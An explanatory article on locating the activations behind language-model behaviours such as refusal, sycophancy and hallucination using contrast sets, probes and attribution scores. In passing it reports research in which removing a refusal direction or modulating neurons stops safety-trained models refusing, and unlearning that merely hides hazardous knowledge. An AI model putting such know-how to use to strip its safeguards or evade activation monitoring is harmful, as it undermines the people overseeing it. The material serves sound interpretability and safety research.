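# Locating the activations behind a language model's behaviour with contrasting examples, and whether the locations hold across tasks

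## What does it mean to locate a behaviour inside a language model?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. For every word it processes, it computes hundreds of thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations. Locating a behaviour inside the model means finding a small part of these activations that goes with the behaviour, such as refusing a request, inventing a fact, flattering the user or matching a verb to its subject. Researchers usually run the model on examples that show the behaviour and on examples that do not, then look for the activations that differ most. This work belongs to interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) divides the field into finding the parts of a model responsible for a prediction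 and decoding the information those parts hold.

How useful a location is depends on what researchers claim about it, and the possible claims are hard to state without describing some of the model's parts.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta that interpretability researchers use a great deal, the list has 4,096 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two blocks: an attention block and a feedforward block, or MLP. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back, so every token carries a running total through the model, the residual stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues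 (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the step from one layer to the next as

rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ + mᵢ

where rᵢ is the stream after layer i, aᵢ the output of the attention block, mᵢ the output of the MLP, and r₀ the token's original vector. After the last layer the model multiplies the stream at the final token by one more matrix, which yields a score for every token in the vocabulary. It turns the scores into probabilities and draws the next token from them.

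This description comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which compares the stream to a channel through which all layers communicate. The stream does no processing itself, and whatever one layer adds stays there until a later layer cancels it. This additive form makes localisation look feasible. Because the final stream is a sum, the final scores are sums too (setting aside a rescaling step), so one can calculate how much each component added directly to a given token's score. But a component in layer 5, for example, also changes the input to every later layer, and these indirect effects are harder to separate.

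An attention head moves information between tokens, and each attention block contains several heads working in parallel. For each token, a head computes weights over that token and the earlier ones, linearly transforms their streams, averages them using those weights, and adds the result to the current token's stream. In "the keys to the cabinet", a head could carry the information that "keys" is plural forward to "cabinet", where the model must choose between "is" and "are". Elhage and colleagues stress that one part of the head's parameters determines which tokens it draws on, and a separate part determines what information it carries over.

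MLP neurons, by contrast, work on one token at a time. A neuron computes a single number from the stream, its activation, and then adds that number times a fixed vector back to the stream:

contribution of neuron u = nᵤ × wᵤ

The activation nᵤ changes with every token, while the vector wᵤ, which *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026) calls the "output vector", is fixed after training. In the simplest design, the activation is a weighted sum of the stream's entries put through a nonlinear function. Llama models multiply two such sums together, one of which acts as a gate, but the formulas in *Weight Patching* (2026) show that the neuron's output is still the activation multiplied by wᵤ.

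*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron that promotes the same next word in two unrelated texts. Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B promotes "John" in a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when this neuron activates does not mention John, so anyone who looked only at its inputs would have missed its effect on the output.

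*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes an 8-billion-parameter model with 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads and 14,336 MLP neurons, for a total of 1,024 heads and 458,752 neurons. A prompt of a hundred tokens produces about 46 million neuron activations, and a method that keeps one neuron in a thousand still selects about 459.

Some researchers select single entries of the residual stream rather than heads or neurons. This choice is harder to justify because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole stream, and every matrix that interacts with it, without changing the model's behaviour. The architecture therefore gives no single entry a meaning of its own. The nonlinear function inside the MLP breaks that symmetry for neurons, which is why Ferrando and colleagues consider them more likely to be individually meaningful.

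Two other kinds of location are not built-in units. One is a direction, a vector in the residual stream that separates examples with a behaviour from examples without it. The most common way to find one is to subtract the average residual stream of the negative examples from that of the positive ones. A direction usually draws on all 4,096 entries of the stream, so it identifies a layer and a line through that layer's space rather than a list of parts.

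A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train to rebuild the model's activations from a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero at any moment. Each number on that list is a feature with its own fixed vector, and many features match a recognisable topic or pattern. Ferrando and colleagues cite a measurement in which the rebuilt activations missed between 1 and 15 per cent of the variance. Researchers still disagree about whether plain neurons are as readable as these features.

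### Three claims that one location can carry

Suppose a team reports two hundred "refusal neurons". This could mean that the neurons' activity indicates when the model refuses (detection), that changing their activity changes whether it refuses (causation), or that they are the only thing controlling refusal (uniqueness). The same distinctions apply to a stairwell lamp with a switch at the top of the stairs, another at the bottom, and an electricity meter in the cellar. The meter runs faster when the lamp is on, so a person can use it to detect the lamp's state but not to turn the lamp off. Flipping the bottom switch changes the light, which shows causation. Testing only that switch, however many times, can't show uniqueness, because it leaves out the top switch, which works just as well.

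Detection means that the selected activations predict the behaviour. Researchers test this by choosing units on some examples and scoring them on others. Ferrando and colleagues warn that even a very accurate probe, a classifier trained on activations, shows only a correlation; the model may not use the information the probe reads out. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) applies one contrast method both to base models, which have only learned to predict text, and to versions further trained as assistants. It finds late-layer neurons with similar differences in activation in both. Changing those neurons reduced refusals in the assistants but had no effect on the base models' behaviour, a difference that the detection evidence alone would not have revealed.

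Activations cause a behaviour if changing them changes the behaviour, so testing for causation requires an intervention. Researchers set units to zero or to an average value (ablation), swap in the values from a different text (patching), or add a multiple of a direction to the stream (steering). But a model can get worse simply because the intervention damaged it. Ferrando and colleagues note that zeroing can push a network into states it never reaches in normal use, in which case the harm is weak evidence of what the units were for. Researchers therefore need to compare the effect with that of changing other units. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*. They used contrasting stories to select the 1 per cent of units most tied to reasoning about other people's beliefs, and zeroed them.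 Across eleven language models, the loss of accuracy was not significantly larger than when they zeroed random units or the units that had responded least.

Uniqueness means that no other units would do as well, and it is the easiest of the three to assume without noticing. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) argues that ablation can harm a model's performance without removing all the units that matter, so a successful ablation does not show that the selection is complete. It also does not show that only these units can disrupt the behaviour when ablated, because a behaviour that depends on a chain of steps through many layers will fail if any step is broken.

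A stricter test takes two measurements. Arora and colleagues first hold everything outside the selected set at its average value and measure how much of the behaviour remains, which ideally is all of it. They then hold only the selected set at its average, and ideally none of the behaviour remains. The second measurement helps show whether the selected set is the only part of the model that can produce the behaviour, because a spare mechanism elsewhere would keep the behaviour going.

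There is reason to expect that a model has spare components that can produce the same behaviour. Ferrando and colleagues review early studies in which removing a sizeable fraction of a model's attention heads did little harm to its performance, and later ones in which components further down the network compensated for an ablated one, which the field calls self-repair. Shone and Dunlap found that many neurons usually have to be changed before a model gets a fact wrong. Self-repair also makes the causal test harder to interpret, because silencing a component that normally produces a behaviour can have little effect if another compensates.

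### What the locations are for

Different uses depend on different claims among the three. Monitoring needs only detection, as long as it works on the texts the monitor will be used on. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team now puts more weight on inspecting internal activations directly, because it is concerned that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems with no written reasoning. The same team also investigates incidents to establish what caused a model to take an unwanted action, which requires a causal claim.

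Targeted correction requires finding a cause of the behaviour, so someone who wants a model to flatter less has to change something that produces flattery. To remove a behaviour for good, that cause must also be nearly the only one, or other causes will bring the behaviour back. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons for both detection and steering. Neurons chosen without any labelled examples generally beat keyword and similarity search at detecting harmful text, but usually did worse than trained classifiers. When used for steering, these neurons did about as well as trained methods.

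A third use is to find out what a round of training changed, by comparing the same units before and after. Shone and Dunlap did this for "unlearning", training meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, and concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. If so, the place where training changed the model may not be where the capability is located. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* reaches a related conclusion about refusal, that the late-layer difference between the two kinds of prompt already exists in the base model and later training connects it to behaviour.

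### Where the method came from

The idea of subtracting one condition from another is older than language models. Neuroscientists call it a functional localizer, and Fedorenko and colleagues introduced a widely used version for language in 2010. *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025) describes an example in which people read English sentences and then strings of non-words. For each person, the researchers take the difference in response at each voxel, a small cube of brain tissue. Seeing letters and reading along occur in both conditions, so their effects cancel out. If the control is good, the remaining difference is due to language.

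What a comparison locates depends largely on the control condition. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) recounts that researchers find the areas involved in thinking about other minds by comparing stories in which a character holds a false belief with stories about a picture that contains false information. Both kinds of story involve something that misrepresents the world, but only the first involves a mind. If the control had been a story about the weather, the difference would have reflected several abilities at once.

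According to Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, researchers first interpreted deep networks through their neurons, until they found that many neurons respond to seemingly unrelated inputs. Two 2022 papers nonetheless looked for behaviour in single neurons of transformers. Dai and colleagues traced individual facts to what they called knowledge neurons. Wang and colleagues reported skill neurons, whose activations predicted the correct label in a classification task and whose disruption lowered performance on it.

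In 2023 researchers turned to directions in a model's activations. Ferrando and colleagues describe how Turner and colleagues changed a model's output by adding a vector to the residual stream during generation, which they called activation addition, and how Marks and Tegmark obtained directions by subtracting one average from another. Arditi and colleagues combined these approaches in 2024. They subtracted the average stream on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones, and found that removing the resulting direction stopped safety-trained models from refusing. A single vector seemed to account for a behaviour that developers had trained extensively, and much of the later work on localisation either builds on that result or tests whether other vectors are involved.

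In the same year, AlKhamissi and colleagues applied the brain-imaging method itself to language models. They ran a language localizer and found a small set of units whose ablation significantly impaired performance on linguistic tasks. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) narrows the contrast to grammar by comparing grammatical sentences with matching ungrammatical ones, and keeps the 1 per cent of residual-stream units that differ most. A clear advantage of using the method on language models is that anyone with the weights can switch off the chosen units in seconds and run the same sentences again. Neuroscientists can rarely do this with a chosen patch of a healthy brain.

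## How do contrasting examples single out particular activations?

Researchers usually record some quantity for every unit on a contrast set, which is a collection of positive and negative examples. From these recordings they compute a contrast score for each unit, which measures how differently it behaves on the two kinds of example. They then rank the units by score and keep the highest-scoring ones. Methods differ in what they record, at which token they record it, how they compare the two kinds of example and where they set the cutoff. These choices can lead to almost entirely different selections from the same model and data.

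The simplest comparison is subtraction. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021) ranked neurons by the difference between their average activations on words with a property and on words without it. It proposed this as an alternative to ranking neurons by a trained classifier's weights, where faults in the classifier can distort the ranking. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) compared subtraction with several other scores, including mutual information, which measures how much information a neuron's activation gives about an example's class, and the F-statistic, which divides the spread between classes by the spread within them.

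### Subtracting one average from another

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, subtract whole residual streams. They use multiple-choice questions with two answers, one of which shows a behaviour such as sycophancy and the other its opposite. Each question appears twice, once followed by the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once by the other letter, and the researchers record the residual stream at that letter. For layer L and N questions, the direction is

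v_L = (1/N) × Σᵢ [ r_L(question i, positive letter) − r_L(question i, negative letter) ]

Pairing the prompts cancels most of what they share, such as their topic and wording. The arithmetic would be the same without pairs, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages. The letter, "A" or "B", does not cancel within a pair. Activations always separate by letter, so the researchers check that they also separate by behaviour. An earlier version of the method, by Turner and colleagues, used a single pair of prompts. Averaging over hundreds of pairs removes much of the noise.

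The formula gives a vector for every layer but doesn't show which layer to use. Panickssery and colleagues add each layer's vector to the stream in turn, once with a positive and once with a negative sign, and look for the layer where this most changes the answers to 50 held-out questions. They therefore use the contrasting examples to find the direction, but choose the layer by intervening on the model. Calculating the vector requires only forward passes, which are ordinary runs of the model, and took less than five minutes on one graphics processor. Like other directions, the vector does not single out any units.

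Contrastive neuron attribution, the method of *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, makes the same subtraction separately for each MLP neuron. It has four steps:

1. Run the positive and negative prompts through the model.
2. Record every neuron's activation at the last token of each prompt.
3. Subtract each neuron's average on the negative prompts from its average on the positive ones.
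4. Keep the 0.1 per cent of neurons with the largest differences, whatever their sign.

In the notation used earlier, where nᵤ is the activation of neuron u, the score is

δᵤ = mean of nᵤ over positive prompts − mean of nᵤ over negative prompts

and the selected set contains the neurons with the largest |δᵤ|. Because the sign doesn't count, a neuron that falls silent on harmful requests can enter the set as easily as one that becomes active. All layers compete in a single ranking, which spares the researcher the choice of a layer. But the ranking compares raw numbers, so a layer whose activations generally run larger will tend to supply more of the selection for that reason alone.

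The method selects a fixed share of neurons, so it returns just as many even when the two sets of prompts don't differ in any way that matters to the model. Chance differences are a real risk when the sets are small. The main refusal test uses 100 prompts on each side, but the other tasks use only eight. With eight, the standard error of the difference is half the standard deviation of the neuron's activation.

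Some neurons are highly active on almost any text, and subtraction cancels only the constant part of their activation. A neuron that hovers around 50 can easily differ by 2 between two small sets by chance, which ranks it above a quiet neuron that goes from 0 to 1 every time. The method therefore filters out any neuron that is among the 0.1 per cent most active on at least 80 per cent of a varied set of prompts.

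*Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) offers some evidence that a neuron's general activity is a poor guide to its importance for a task. It scored neurons by their estimated impact on the model's processing, then switched off just 28 at a time. Switching off the neurons with the highest average impact made a negligible difference, but performance fell by 17.8 per cent when the 28 were instead those whose average impact differed most between random text and questions from HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning.

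### Measuring what a unit writes

A neuron's contribution to the residual stream depends on both its activation and its output vector, so even a large activation changes little if the vector is short. One remedy is to score neurons by what they add to the residual stream rather than by how active they are.

For attention heads there is hardly an alternative, since a head's output is already a vector and offers no single activation to subtract. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, scores each head by how much its addition to the stream changes between the two sets:

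score of head h = ‖ W_h × (v̄⁺ − v̄⁻) ‖

Here v̄⁺ and v̄⁻ are the head's average outputs at the last token of the positive and negative prompts, and the matrix W_h converts a head's output into the vector added to the stream. The double bars mean a vector's length. In the sycophancy contrast, a user proposes an answer to a trivia question and asks whether it is correct. The proposed answer is wrong in one set of prompts and right in the other.

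Pandey keeps the top K heads, where K is the square root of the total number of heads, rounded up. This gives 15 of 208 heads in Gemma-2-2B (a small model from Google), 32 of 1,024 in Llama-3.1-8B and 72 of 5,120 in Llama-3.1-70B. The rule makes tasks easy to compare, because two unrelated selections of K heads out of N share about one head on average (K²/N), so an overlap well above one is more than expected by chance. But K does not depend on how many heads a behaviour uses, and the share of heads kept falls from 7 per cent in Gemma-2-2B to 1.4 per cent in Llama-3.1-70B.

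The score is the length of the change and omits its direction, so two heads that push the stream in opposite directions both score high, even if their effects cancel. The score also doesn't measure any effect on the model's answer, so a head can rank high for writing something that later layers don't use. Pandey also patched each head with its output on the matching prompt and compared the resulting change in the answer with the head's score. In three models with up to 8 billion parameters, the correlation was between 0.41 and 0.61, so the score accounts for between about a sixth and a little over a third of the variation in measured effect.

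Comparing lengths across layers can fail. In Gemma-3-27B, attention heads in the first layer write changes about a hundred times as long as those from other layers, so these heads dominate the ranking. Pandey attributes this to the model's architecture.

### Letting a classifier choose

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) look for neurons associated with hallucination, a model's confident statement of false facts. They collect 1,000 trivia questions that a model answers correctly ten times out of ten and 1,000 that it answers wrongly every time. GPT-4o then marks the answer tokens in each response.

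For each neuron and each token, they calculate the size of its contribution relative to the output of the whole MLP, a measure called CETT:

CETTᵤ = |nᵤ| × ‖wᵤ‖ / ‖m‖

The numerator is the length of the vector the neuron adds to the stream, and m is the total output of the MLP in that layer. Gao and colleagues describe the ratio as the fraction of the information flow that belongs to the neuron. This description is loose because the fractions need not add up to one. For example, two neurons that add equal and opposite vectors can both have high ratios even though their contributions cancel out.

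Each response yields two lists with one number per neuron, the average CETT over the answer tokens and the average over all other tokens. Only the answer tokens of wrong responses count as positive examples. The negative examples are the answer tokens of correct responses and the other tokens of both kinds of response. This steers the selection away from neurons that are active whenever the model states a fact, or whenever it writes anything. (The label formula printed in the paper swaps right and wrong answers, but the accompanying text makes the intended classes clear.)

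The lists go into a linear probe, which estimates

probability of hallucination = σ( Σᵤ θᵤ × xᵤ )

where xᵤ is the neuron's average CETT, θᵤ is its weight, and σ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. Training looks for the weights that minimise

prediction error + λ × Σᵤ |θᵤ|

The second term, an L1 penalty, adds λ to the loss for every unit of a weight's size. A neuron's weight stays nonzero only if it reduces the error by more than the penalty it adds, and most weights end at exactly zero. Gao and colleagues call the neurons with positive weights H-Neurons. These usually make up less than 0.1 per cent of all neurons.

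The size of the set depends on λ. A high value can exclude neurons that matter for hallucination, while a low one includes neurons that the model needs for other purposes. Gao and colleagues try a range of values and choose the one that maximises the sum of the probe's accuracy on held-out responses and the model's accuracy on trivia questions while the selected neurons are suppressed. Because this intervention helps determine which neurons are selected, a later finding that suppressing them does little harm to the model's trivia answers is partly guaranteed.

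A probe also differs from a ranking in that it assesses all the neurons together. If two neurons carry the same information, both rank highly, but the probe may keep one and give the other a weight of zero, so a zero weight is not evidence that a neuron is uninvolved. A positive weight does not always mean that a neuron is more active on hallucinations, because a neuron can also get a positive weight by correcting errors that another neuron introduces.

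*A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) compared two ways of selecting neurons that distinguish human from machine-written text in BERT, an older language model. One used an L1 probe. The other calculated each neuron's AUROC, the chance that a random positive example activates it more than a random negative one, and kept the neurons above 0.7 or below 0.3 that also passed a significance test. The two selections shared only 5 to 19 per cent of their combined neurons. On text from four of the machine writers, including GPT-4, classifiers using the L1 selection did as well or better with 4 to 13 times fewer neurons.

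*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) compared the L1 method with a plain difference in means at several selection sizes. The L1 method worked better for very small sets, but the difference in means generally did better once the set reached somewhere between five and ten neurons.

### Working back from the output

Unlike the scores described so far, attribution methods take account of the model's output. They start from a number that summarises the output and trace it back through the network to estimate how much each unit contributed. This requires a backward pass, which computes each unit's gradient, the rate at which the output number changes when the unit's value changes slightly.

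*Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) combines attribution with a contrast between harmful and harmless prompts to select rows of weight matrices rather than neurons. Each linear step in a transformer multiplies its input by a matrix, and each row of that matrix produces one number of the result. Zeroing a row makes that number zero on every input. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,376,256 such rows in its layers. Two thirds of them compute the two sums that a Llama neuron multiplies together to get its activation, so zeroing either of a neuron's two rows makes its activation zero. The remaining rows, which are in the attention blocks and the matrix that carries the MLP's output back to the stream, don't correspond to neurons.

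The output number is a margin between refusal and compliance, taken at the last token of the prompt:

m(x) = average score of refusal openings − average score of compliance openings

The openings are the first tokens of phrases from two lists, one with phrases such as "Unfortunately" and the other with phrases such as "Sure". Each list has up to 40 phrases. The paper's algorithm uses this formula, but the paper's text describes comparing the highest-scoring token from each list, which can give a different margin for the same prompt.

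An attribution method then assigns each row a signed relevance to the margin. Eswar and colleagues use two methods, layer-wise relevance propagation and integrated gradients. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts at the top layer and works down, dividing the margin among the units that fed into it. Integrated gradients averages the gradient at 16 steps between a baseline of zero and the actual input. A positive relevance means that the row pushed the model towards refusing, and a negative one means that it pushed the model towards complying. The researchers want to make the model refuse harmful requests more often by zeroing rows, so they keep only the push towards compliance and average it over each set of prompts.

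Next they replace each average with the row's percentile rank within its layer, from 0 to 1, and subtract:

Cᵢ = rankᵢ(harmful prompts) − rankᵢ(harmless prompts)

Sᵢ = Cᵢ − λ × rankᵢ(ordinary text)

The last term penalises rows that matter for predicting ordinary text, because the model needs those rows for fluency. If a row ranks at 0.9 in its layer for pushing towards compliance on harmful prompts and at 0.3 on harmless ones, C is 0.6. If the same row ranks at 0.4 for ordinary text and λ is 0.5, its final score S is 0.4. The method selects the rows with the highest final scores.

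Ranking within layers prevents the kind of accident that Pandey found in Gemma-3-27B, because a layer with larger numbers can't crowd out the others. But ranks don't measure size, so every layer has a top-ranked row, even a layer in which no row has much influence on the margin.

Eswar and colleagues also ranked rows by their average activation size instead of the contrastive score. In Llama-3.1-8B, at most 0.01 per cent of the top rows by activation size had a contrast C with an absolute value above 0.5, compared with 1.9 to 8.5 per cent of the top rows by attribution. Most of the top rows by activation size were highly active but not specific to refusal.

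A simpler attribution score comes from Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. It multiplies a neuron's activation by its gradient:

aᵤ = | nᵤ × ∂ log p / ∂nᵤ |

where p is the probability of the token that the model considers most likely to come next. The product estimates how much log p would change if the neuron's activation went to zero. As a check, the researchers looked for neurons that earlier work had tied to addition in Llama-3.1-8B. Depending on the type of problem, the 40 highest-scoring neurons in the relevant layer included between 61 and 93 per cent of them.

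Shilov and colleagues score neurons on each prompt separately, without a contrast set, and look for groups of neurons that repeatedly score high together. They also remove 17 neurons that rank near the top of their layer on more than a fifth of all prompts, a filter much like the one in contrastive neuron attribution.

The paper's comparison of scores is the most direct evidence available on what gradients add. It uses the same prompts for every score and reports coverage, the share of prompts for which at least one small group of neurons passed the ablation tests in at least one layer. Activation times gradient reached 9.94 per cent, compared with 2.72 per cent for raw activations, 2.53 per cent for standardised activations and about 3 per cent for the paper's random baseline. Multiplying the activation by the length of the output vector, as CETT does before it divides by the MLP's total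 output, hardly helped, reaching 2.74 per cent. This is a poor result for scores that don't use gradients, but it doesn't quite settle how well contrastive scores work, because subtracting a control set removes some of the always-active neurons that spoil a ranking based on single prompts.

### One invented example, three different winners

The following numbers are made up. A researcher measures three neurons' activations on two positive and two negative examples and wants to keep the best neuron.

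| | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive examples | 0.9, 1.1 | 14, 6 | 1.3, 0.7 |
| Negative examples | 0.1, −0.1 | 8, 4 | 0.7, 0.3 |
| Difference in means | 1 | **4** | 0.5 |
| Pooled spread within classes | 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.25 |
| Difference ÷ spread | **10** | 1.3 | 2 |
| Gradient of the output | 0.1 | 0.5 | 6 |
| Difference × gradient | 0.1 | 2 | **3** |

Contrastive neuron attribution scores neurons by raw difference, which puts neuron B first. Its activations average 10 on the positive examples and 6 on the negative ones, a gap of 4. But the whole gap depends on one positive example, with an activation of 14. Without it, the positive average would also be 6.

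Dividing the gap by the spread guards against this. B's standard deviation is 4 on the positive examples and 2 on the negative ones, which pool to √((4² + 2²)/2), or about 3.2, so B's gap of 4 is only 1.3 times the spread. Neuron A has a smaller gap, but its activations hardly vary within each class, so its gap is ten times the spread and A ranks first. Statisticians call this ratio Cohen's d. Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, use it to find neurons that respond to harmful requests, because outliers can inflate raw differences. They also require a large raw gap, which excludes neurons whose difference is consistent but tiny.

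Multiplying by the gradient ranks neuron C first. Its activations differ by only 0.5 on average, but the output is sixty times as sensitive to C as to A. For simplicity, the example uses one gradient per neuron for all four texts. In a real model the gradient varies from text to text, so researchers multiply before they average.

An L1 probe would favour B when its penalty, λ, is high and A when it is lower. With equally many positive and negative examples, the first neuron to receive a weight as λ decreases from a very high value is always the one with the largest difference in means, here B. As λ decreases further, most of the weight moves to A, which separates the classes without error. The choice of λ can therefore change which neurons a probe selects as well as how many.

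A is the right choice for detecting the behaviour, while C is more promising for changing it, although the gradient only describes the effect of small changes and an ablation is a large one. In real networks, the neurons that best separate two classes can be entirely different from those that most influence the output. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) examined a small transformer that classifies elliptic curves, which are equations studied in number theory, by a property called rank. Of the 512 neurons in the layer it analysed, none of the ten with the strongest influence on the output were among the hundred that best separated the two classes.

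### What each method needs and what it can miss

| Method | What it needs | What it keeps | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive activation addition (Panickssery and colleagues) | Forward passes on paired prompts; trial interventions to choose a layer | One direction in one layer | Which units produce the direction |
| Contrastive neuron attribution (*Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*) | Forward passes on two sets of prompts | 0.1 per cent of MLP neurons | Neurons with small activations and large effects |
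| Head score (Pandey) | Forward passes on two sets of prompts | About √N attention heads | Whether the change affects the answer |
| H-Neurons (Gao and colleagues) | Responses marked right or wrong, with the answer tokens located; a trained probe; trial suppressions to set λ | MLP neurons with positive weights | Neurons that duplicate a selected one |
| Contrastive attribution (Eswar and colleagues) | Matched prompts; lists of opening words; ordinary text; backward passes | Rows of weight matrices | Refusals and agreements with unusual openings |

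All five methods depend on labels, but the labels describe different things. In contrastive neuron attribution, they describe the prompt: a request counts as positive if it is harmful, whether or not the model refuses it. The selected neurons may therefore respond to harm in the request rather than to the decision to refuse. Gao and colleagues label what the model did, which is closer to the behaviour but requires sampling ten answers to every question and checking them. Attribution specifies the behaviour through the list of openings, so its results depend on how well that list represents the behaviour.

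Layer-wise relevance propagation takes one backward pass per prompt, integrated gradients takes sixteen, and the activation-based scores take none. All of them take minutes to compute for a few hundred prompts and a model of 8 billion parameters. Gradients require more memory than forward passes, though, so a researcher who can run a very large model may not have enough memory to compute its gradients.

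The token at which a method measures activations limits what it can find. Contrastive neuron attribution, the head score and contrastive attribution all use the last token of the prompt, just before the model replies. Shilov and colleagues do the same, but point out that this misses any neurons that process the numbers in a sum such as "2+5=" at the numbers' own, earlier tokens. Gao and colleagues measure during the answer, which captures the moment of the false statement but can't show whether anything in the model differed before the answer began.

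Averaging can also hide differences between the classes. A neuron whose activation is +3 on half the positive examples, −3 on the other half and 0 on every negative example has a difference in means of zero. Contrastive neuron attribution would discard it, even though the size of its activation separates the classes perfectly. CETT would detect it because it takes the absolute value before averaging. But for the same reason, CETT cannot distinguish a neuron at +3 on positive examples and −3 on negative ones from a neuron that never changes.

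Since each score misses something different, some researchers combine several. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) searches for neurons that respond to emotion in a model that processes both images and text. Its scores include Cohen's d and a count of how often a neuron is among the most active 1 per cent of its layer, which does not depend on the scale of the activations. It ranks the neurons separately by each score and merges the rankings, giving a neuron the worst possible rank in any list that omits it. It then chooses how many neurons to keep, from 32 to 512, by testing how well those neurons alone classify a separate validation set. Researchers who merge rankings must still choose which scores to include. In the example, the three invented neurons tie when their ranks are averaged over the three scores, because each comes first once, second once and third once. Any fourth score that ranks them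 would therefore determine their order.

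## What makes a good set of contrasting examples?

A contrast score reflects every difference between the positive and negative examples, not only the behaviour. If the positive examples are also longer, or mostly about crime, or mostly answered with the letter A, activations that respond to length, crime or the letter A will score highly too. Neither subtraction nor a probe can separate these properties from the behaviour if they always occur together in the data.

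A simplified model shows what survives the subtraction. Suppose that each property of a text adds its own vector to the residual stream. Then

difference in means = b + Σₖ (pₖ⁺ − pₖ⁻) × cₖ

where b is the behaviour's vector, cₖ is the vector of some other property k, and pₖ⁺ and pₖ⁻ are the shares of positive and negative examples that have this property. A property cancels only if it is equally common on both sides. If 90 per cent of the positive examples and 10 per cent of the negative ones are about cooking, 80 per cent of the cooking vector remains. Collecting more examples of the same kind reduces random noise but leaves this imbalance as it was.

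*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) measured how much an uneven mix of topics in the examples harms steering vectors. It built vectors for ten concepts, first from a set with a natural mix of topics and then from a set of the same size with about 90 per cent of its examples from one topic group. One method it tested was grand-mean centering, which subtracts an overall average from the activations. This method's score on a steering benchmark fell from 0.565 with the natural mix to 0.306 with the skewed set. Its vector from the skewed set had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic's own direction (1 means that two vectors point the same way, 0 that they are perpendicular). Removing the vector's component along the topic direction raised the score to 0.583, which is good evidence that topic had caused the drop.

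### Loose prompts, matched pairs and sorted answers

The small refusal set in *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* has eight harmful and eight harmless prompts. In each group, four prompts open with "How do I", two with "Write" and two with "Explain how to", so the groups largely match in form, but they differ in subject matter. The harmful prompts are about subjects like theft and fraud, while the harmless ones are about baking, sorting a list or changing a tyre, so a neuron that responds to any mention of crime could rank high. The main refusal test has 100 prompts on each side, which dilutes the influence of any single topic, but it still compares harmful subjects with harmless ones. This difference in subject matter may be why the method finds similar neurons in base models, which seldom refuse, and why changing those neurons altered the topic or wording of the base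 models' output.

Paired prompts can still differ in more than the property they are meant to isolate. One pair in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026), meant to isolate formality, contrasts a request for a professional email summarising quarterly performance with a request to text a friend about how the quarter went. The two also differ in medium, reader and probably length.

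The two examples in a properly matched pair differ in only one thing. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses a template to produce pairs such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad", with 100 different subjects for each concept. Both sentences in a pair have the same subject and grammar, so these cancel exactly. But the words "happy" and "sad" differ in more than the emotion they name, and adding subjects can't average out those other differences because every pair uses the same two words. Varying the words, with "cheerful" and "miserable" in some pairs, would help.

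The hallucination study by Gao and colleagues sorts the model's own answers by whether they are correct. It keeps only the questions that the model gets right all ten times or wrong all ten times, which removes lucky guesses and occasional slips. Both sets of answers come from the same model, on the same task, with the same sampling settings.

However, the filter keeps only questions that the model answered correctly all ten times or incorrectly all ten times, so the two sides contain entirely different questions. The questions that a model always gets wrong are presumably about more obscure things, so a neuron that responds to rare names could separate the two sides without having anything to do with making up an answer. Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question would avoid this problem, but it would require the mixed cases that the filter discards, where chance partly determines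 which answer is right.

The definition of a wrong answer also matters a great deal. Gao and colleagues require the model to give incorrect answers rather than say it doesn't know. In a replication, *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) count explicit refusals as incorrect. Their set would therefore include a question that the model declined to answer ten times as a hallucination, although declining is close to the opposite of inventing a fact.

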